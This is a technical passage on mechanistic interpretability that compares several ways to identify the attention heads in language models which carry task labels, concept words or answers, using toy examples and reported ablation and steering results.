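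The method, Task Subspace Logit Attribution, starts from the unembedding vectors of the labels. These vectors span a subspace, which contains everything one can reach by adding multiples of them. If $U$ is the matrix with the label vectors as its columns, then $P$ projects any vector onto this subspace, and the task-recognition score of a head output $\mathbf{o}$ is the length of its projection:

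$$\mathrm{TR}(\mathbf{o})=\|P\mathbf{o}\|,\qquad P=U(U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

The task-learning score takes the logit that the head adds to the correct label $y^*$, subtracts the logit it adds to each of the other labels, averages over those $r-1$ labels, and divides by the task-recognition score:

$$\mathrm{TL}(\mathbf{o})=\frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{y\neq y^*}\frac{\mathbf{o}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{y^*}-\mathbf{u}_{y})}{\|P\mathbf{o}\|}$$

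Here $\mathbf{u}_y$ is the unembedding vector of label $y$.

### A two-label example

As an example, a residual stream might have three coordinates, with unembedding vectors (2, 1, 0) for "positive", (2, −1, 0) for "negative" and (0, 0, 1) for "the". The two label vectors span the plane of the first two coordinates, so projecting onto their subspace sets the third coordinate to zero. The correct answer is "positive".

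| Head | Output | Logit for "positive" | Logit for "negative" | TR score | TL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0, 2) | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| B | (0, 3, 4) | 3 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | (0, 0.3, 4) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| D | (−6, 0, 2) | −12 | −12 | 6 | 0 |

Lieberum and colleagues earlier searched for task-learning heads using only the logit of the correct label. That method would rank head A first, although A raises the logit of "negative" just as much as that of the correct label. The new score is zero for head A and selects head B instead.

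If the stream is (1, 0, 10) before these heads write to it, the model needs both A and B to answer correctly:

| Heads that write | Stream | "positive" | "negative" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 10) | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| A | (7, 0, 12) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| B | (1, 3, 14) | 5 | −1 | 14 |
| A and B | (7, 3, 16) | 17 | 11 | 16 |

Without A, the model answers "the". Without B, it has to guess between the labels.

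Heads C and D each show a weakness in one of the scores. Head C has the same task-learning score as B, even though its effect on the labels is ten times smaller, because the score depends only on the direction of the output within the subspace. Head D has the same task-recognition score as A, even though it pushes both labels down, because the score is a length and has no sign. A researcher should therefore also check the average label logit of a supposed task-recognition head.

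The task-recognition score also ignores whatever the head writes outside the subspace. An output of (6, 0, 60) scores 6, like head A, while pushing mostly towards "the". This matters for the theorem that Yang, Cho and Inoue offer in support of the score, which concerns the *share* of the output in the subspace, $s=\|P\mathbf{o}\|/\|\mathbf{o}\|$. For two labels and a stream of $d$ numbers, it states that the output projects more strongly onto the label subspace than onto any of $n-1$ random competitors with a probability of at least

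$$1-(n-1)(1-s^2)^{(d-2)/2}$$

With $d=4{,}096$ and all of the roughly eight billion token pairs in a 128,000-token vocabulary as competitors, a share of 0.13 is enough to put this above 99.9%. But the competing pairs aren't random. The method assumes that related words lie in a common subspace, so that a head found with "positive" and "negative" will also work for "favourable" and "unfavourable".

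Yang, Cho and Inoue tested this assumption with 18 sentiment words. Each word's vector had a longer projection onto the span of the other 17 than onto the span of 17 random tokens. This is good evidence for a sentiment subspace of up to 17 dimensions, but the scores for a sentiment task use only the two dimensions its labels provide. A more direct test, on the film-review dataset SST-2, changed the labels to "favourable" and "unfavourable" after the heads had been chosen. In five of six models, all except Qwen2.5-32B, removing the task-recognition heads then did more damage than removing heads chosen by the labels' logits.

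### Removing the label heads

For each dataset, Yang, Cho and Inoue summed each head's scores over 50 prompts and kept the top 3% of heads by each score, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B. Cut-offs from 1% to 10% gave the same pattern. The six models have 3 to 34 billion parameters, and the seven datasets have two to six labels each. They measured accuracy and how often the model's answer was any of the labels, right or wrong. The table gives the averages over datasets for Llama-3-8B.

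| Examples in the prompt | Task-recognition heads removed | Task-learning heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Share of answers that are labels falls from nearly 100% to about 20% | Accuracy falls by about 30%, the share of labels by about 10% |
| Letters of the example texts scrambled | Accuracy still collapses | Almost no effect |
| Labels replaced by digits | Little effect | Accuracy falls much as before |
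| Labels swapped | Accuracy falls to near zero | Accuracy rises |

The first row matches the toy model. Without task-recognition heads, the model stops answering with labels. It still uses labels without task-learning heads, but chooses among them badly. Random guessing would score about 40% on average across these datasets.

Part of the result for task-recognition heads may follow from how the researchers chose them. The chosen heads write most strongly along the label vectors, so removing them takes a large direct contribution away from the label logits, whatever their role. The comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out, because random heads write little in those directions. A stricter control would subtract the chosen heads' outputs from the final residual stream only, leaving in place everything later layers computed from them. If the share of labels fell just as far, the direct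 contribution would explain the result.

The digit test is more informative about task-learning heads. They still matter when the answers are 1 and 0, which they should not if they only raised "positive" over "negative". They probably carry the sentiment of the text in a form that later layers can turn into either kind of label. Task-recognition heads stop mattering, which suggests that they carry the label words rather than the idea of judging sentiment, and that the name "task recognition" somewhat overstates what they do.

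In the three Llama models, removing the task-recognition heads found on SST-2 also brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets with quite different labels, such as "true" and "false". Removing heads tied to two sentiment words shouldn't have this effect. The heads might instead copy whatever label words the examples contain, since they attend to the example labels more than other heads do and overlap strongly with induction heads. But they should then copy digits too, and the digit test suggests that the model doesn't need them when the labels are digits.

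Task-learning heads attend mostly to the text the model has to classify. They also vary more between datasets and sit in earlier layers. This order makes sense if the model starts solving the task before it recognises it. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that the correct label pulls ahead of the wrong ones within a few layers, while labels as a group overtake unrelated tokens much later.

### Steering with the label heads

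Yang, Cho and Inoue built a function vector from each set of heads, averaging over 50 prompts, and inserted it at the last token in the middle layer to steer a model given no examples. Vectors from task-recognition heads brought accuracy back to about the level the models reach with examples. Vectors from task-learning heads restored less accuracy, except in the two Qwen models, where they worked equally well. The researchers conclude that models without examples fail mainly because they don't recognise the task.

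The averaging alone could produce this difference. On a negative review, head B should write something like (0, −3, 4). If half of the 50 reviews are positive and half negative, its average is (0, 0, 4), which favours neither label. Head A writes (6, 0, 2) for both kinds of review, so averaging doesn't change its output. A task-learning vector made this way contains no information about which label is correct for a new review, however important its heads are on real prompts. A fair test would insert each head's output from a prompt with the same review.

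The ranking reversed when the task was to *write* a positive or negative film review. A language model rated the results from 0 to 10, and task-learning vectors earned the higher ratings in most models. In Yi-34B, steering made the reviews worse than with no intervention. Task-learning vectors also came out ahead on book reviews. The researchers think these heads link the requested sentiment to the text. But a vector averaged over positive and negative reviews can't contain the sentiment of a particular request, so the vectors may have helped mainly by making the output sound like a review, which also counted toward the ratings.

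The method can also handle tasks with many answers by treating all of them as labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue did this for prompts that combine two tasks, such as "France, big → Paris, small". They identified the task-recognition heads for the capital task by how strongly each head writes into the subspace of capital names, and those for the antonym task in the same way, using the adjectives in the dataset. Removing the task-recognition heads of either task damaged performance on the other task, whereas removing the task-learning heads of one hardly affected performance on the other. So the task-recognition heads seem to serve several answer sets, much as (L16, H25) names cities, companies or countries depending on the prompt.

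### Head Pursuit: the words of a concept

Labels are the natural target for classification, but many questions about heads concern a looser group of words, such as colours or country names. For these, *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a head's output the unembedding vectors of a few tokens can reconstruct.

They collect the head's output on many prompts, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, and proceed as follows:

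1. For every token $j$ in the vocabulary, add up the absolute dot products between its unembedding vector and the outputs, and pick the token with the largest total.
2. Approximate every output as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the tokens picked so far. The weights may differ between prompts.
3. Subtract the approximations, and return to step 1 with the remainders.

If $\mathbf{r}(x)$ is what remains of the output on prompt $x$, the choice in step 1 is

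$$j^*=\arg\max_j\sum_x\left|\mathbf{r}(x)\cdot\mathbf{u}_j\right|$$

This is a standard signal-processing algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. Its first step on a single prompt is close to the plain logit lens, except that the absolute value also admits tokens the head pushes down. The subtraction is the main advance, because it removes near-duplicates. Once "American" is in the set, "Americans" has little left to explain. Here are the five tokens that each method gives for two heads of Mistral-7B on trivia questions:

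| Head | Head Pursuit | Logit lens over the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| (L25, H14) | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| (L24, H20) | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |

To rank heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues allow the algorithm to pick only from a list of the concept's words, usually for 50 steps. The score is the share of variance that the resulting approximations $\hat{\mathbf{o}}(x)$ explain. If we measure variance from zero, it is

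$$1-\frac{\sum_x\|\mathbf{o}(x)-\hat{\mathbf{o}}(x)\|^2}{\sum_x\|\mathbf{o}(x)\|^2}$$

With "positive" and "negative" as the list, this measure gives 90% for head A in the toy example (36/40), 36% for B and 0.6% for C. On a single prompt, it is the square of the share $s$ in the theorem above. It therefore corrects the task-recognition score for output outside the subspace. However, it no longer reflects how strongly a head writes, and it still can't distinguish A from D.

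A longer list of words explains more variance, whatever the words are. Fifty random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers would capture about 1.2% of a random output, and the algorithm captures more because it chooses the best directions from the list. An equally long list of unrelated words would give a suitable baseline for each head.

### Editing about 1% of heads

Basile and colleagues test the selected heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads (0.8% of the total) clearly reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country, while performance on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing heads chosen by the average logit they gave to country names reduced performance equally on both kinds of question.

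In the next table, the toxicity results are for Mistral-7B and the rest are for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which takes images as well as text. Each figure is relative to the unedited model, so 1.00 means no change. The random heads come from the same layers as the heads that Head Pursuit selects.

| What the researchers measured | Heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Average logit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
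| Toxic completions of web text | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Toxic answers to prompts written to provoke them | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Colour words in captions | 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Sentiment words in captions | 8 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Accuracy on traffic signs | 8 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on handwritten digits | 32 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The captions lose little in general quality. Reversing 16 colour heads removes only the word "pink" from "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater". Multiplying the same heads by five adds colours, and the model describes "a black and brown dog". Multiplying quantity heads by five changes a caption about two men holding a large cheque to one about two men holding a cheque for ten thousand dollars.

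Head Pursuit has a large advantage for captions, but for digits and the provoking prompts its advantage depends on how many heads the researchers reverse. Reversing eight of its heads cuts accuracy on digits to 0.69, against 1.00 for heads chosen by average logit, but with 32 heads the two methods are nearly equal. On the provoking prompts, they are nearly equal with eight heads, but with 32 Head Pursuit cuts toxic answers to 0.49, against 0.68 for average logit. The comparison doesn't show that Head Pursuit beats the word-list rule for lexical task heads, because an average logit grows with the length of a head's output vector and so favours heads that write strongly, while a top-ten count ignores length. Reversing a head is also a harsher test than removing it, because it subtracts the head's output twice and pushes the model away from colours in a way that never happens in normal use.

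Scoring heads by a list of words can pick out the wrong heads if the vocabulary splits some of those words into pieces. When Basile and colleagues searched for sentiment heads in Gemma 3, such words led the algorithm to heads that write single letters, so they had to limit the list to words that are single tokens. Long task names such as "antonym" would need the same precaution.

The study doesn't use task names as the concept, but the score could be applied to them. With the list "city", "town" and "capital", it would measure how much of a head's output is about the task, whereas the top-ten rule shows only that one such word ranks high. A list of answers such as "Paris", "Tokyo" and "London" would instead find heads that write possible answers.

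### The correct answer as the target

The most direct target is the answer itself. Yang, Li and colleagues look for it in a head's top ten tokens to identify answer heads. Gema, Alex and Minervini, in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure how much a head adds to its logit, and split that amount by the position the head reads from. The contribution of position $j$ to the logit of answer $y$ is

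$$\phi_j=A_{tj}\,(\mathbf{x}_jW_VW_O)\cdot\mathbf{u}_y$$

The prompts are long texts that contain one relevant passage. A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the passage, minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text. Suppose a passage of 20 tokens in a text of 2,000 contributes 1.3, and the other 1,980 tokens contribute 9.9. On average, 20 of those other tokens contribute 0.1, so the score is 1.2. The subtraction filters out heads that promote the answer whichever tokens they attend to.

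In the paper's illustration, the passage mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is the name "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to the logit for "Yuki". Another puts only 8% there but adds 1.3 to that logit. Scoring heads by attention alone would wrongly pick the first one.

In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads reduced the answers' overlap with the reference from 0.401 to zero, while disabling those chosen by the best attention-based ranking reduced it only to 0.292. Gema, Alex and Minervini also tested whether such heads matter only because they contribute to the answer's logit. They disabled other heads that contribute just as much, but mainly from outside the passage, and performance hardly changed. A similar control would be useful for the label heads.

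The ranking works better for groups than for single heads. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching.

A head that names the task would usually score low here, since promoting "city" does little to promote "Tokyo". But one could replace $\mathbf{u}_y$ with the vector for a task word and see which positions contribute to that word. That would test whether (L23, H6) copies "capital" from the instruction, and whether (L16, H25) gets "cities" from the example answers.

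### Scoring the weights alone

All of these scores depend on the prompts one happens to choose. Elhelo and Geva, in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this by scoring pairs of tokens from a head's weights, much as Dar and colleagues did:

$$M=E\,W_VW_O\,W_U$$

$E$ holds the model's input token vectors, so the row of $M$ for "France" ranks tokens by how strongly the head would promote them if its only input were "France". The score for a relation such as country to capital is the share of known pairs in which the second word is among the top $k$ in the first word's row. Elhelo and Geva use $k=25$ for Llama-3.1 and $k=10$ for models with smaller vocabularies. They also reverse the signs in $M$ to find heads that *suppress* the capital.

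The scores were compared with the heads' real outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts such as "This is a document about England". The correlation across heads was 0.85 for capitals, 0.86 for antonyms and 0.68 for English to French. For a word's last letter it was only 0.36, but it rose to 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, so for some relations the context changes what a head does.

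These heads also affect the model's answers. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads only lowered it to 95%. Tasks based on other relations were unaffected. Removing the top heads for comparatives, such as "big" to "bigger", also hurt the other tasks, where accuracy fell from 92% to 63%. The researchers removed up to 150 heads in this model, so the result for capitals doesn't mean that the model stores them all in just a few heads.

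These heads turn "France" into "Paris", as answer heads do. A head's weights can't show whether it names the task on a given prompt, but they could show whether it can produce the name from an example. For (L16, H25), one would score pairs such as "Seoul" and "city", or "Apple" and "company".

### Choosing a score

| Method | Target tokens | Does strength count? | Prompts needed? | Cut-off | What it misses |
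|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-name rule | Names of the task | No | Yes | One listed word in the top ten on 10% of prompts | Names not on the list |
| Task-recognition score | All labels | Yes | Yes | Top 3% of heads | Whether the head raises or lowers the labels |
| Task-learning score | Correct label against the others | No | Yes, with correct labels | Top 3% of heads | How far the head moves the logits |
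| Head Pursuit | Words of a concept | No | Yes, without answers | A fixed number, usually 8 to 32 | Whether the head promotes or suppresses the words |
| Answer-token score | Correct answer | Yes | Yes, with the relevant passage marked | A fixed number, up to 50 | Heads that help only through later layers |
| Weight-based score | Second word of each pair | No | No | 15% of pairs | Where the head attends, and the effect of context |

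The task-name rule is still the right choice for learning whether a model represents a task by name, because none of the other scores, as used in their papers, tests for the name. The label scores suit tasks with a short, closed set of answers, and Head Pursuit suits attempts to add or remove a topic in the output. The answer-token score is better than attention weights for finding where an answer in a long text comes from. The weight-based score is an easy first survey of a new model, since it requires no prompts and covers every head.

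All six methods score heads one at a time and assume that the unembedding matrix can decode their outputs. If several heads do the same job, or if their outputs can't be decoded this way, one has to intervene on groups of heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* does this without choosing the groups in advance. The researchers block many random combinations of heads from attending to the image, then fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's logit from which heads are still active. Each head's coefficient estimates its contribution. Blocking heads one at a time had shown little, because in 80% of cases no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the logit. The regression explained at least 77% of the variance on average in each of ten models, but it requires many more runs than any score in the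 table.
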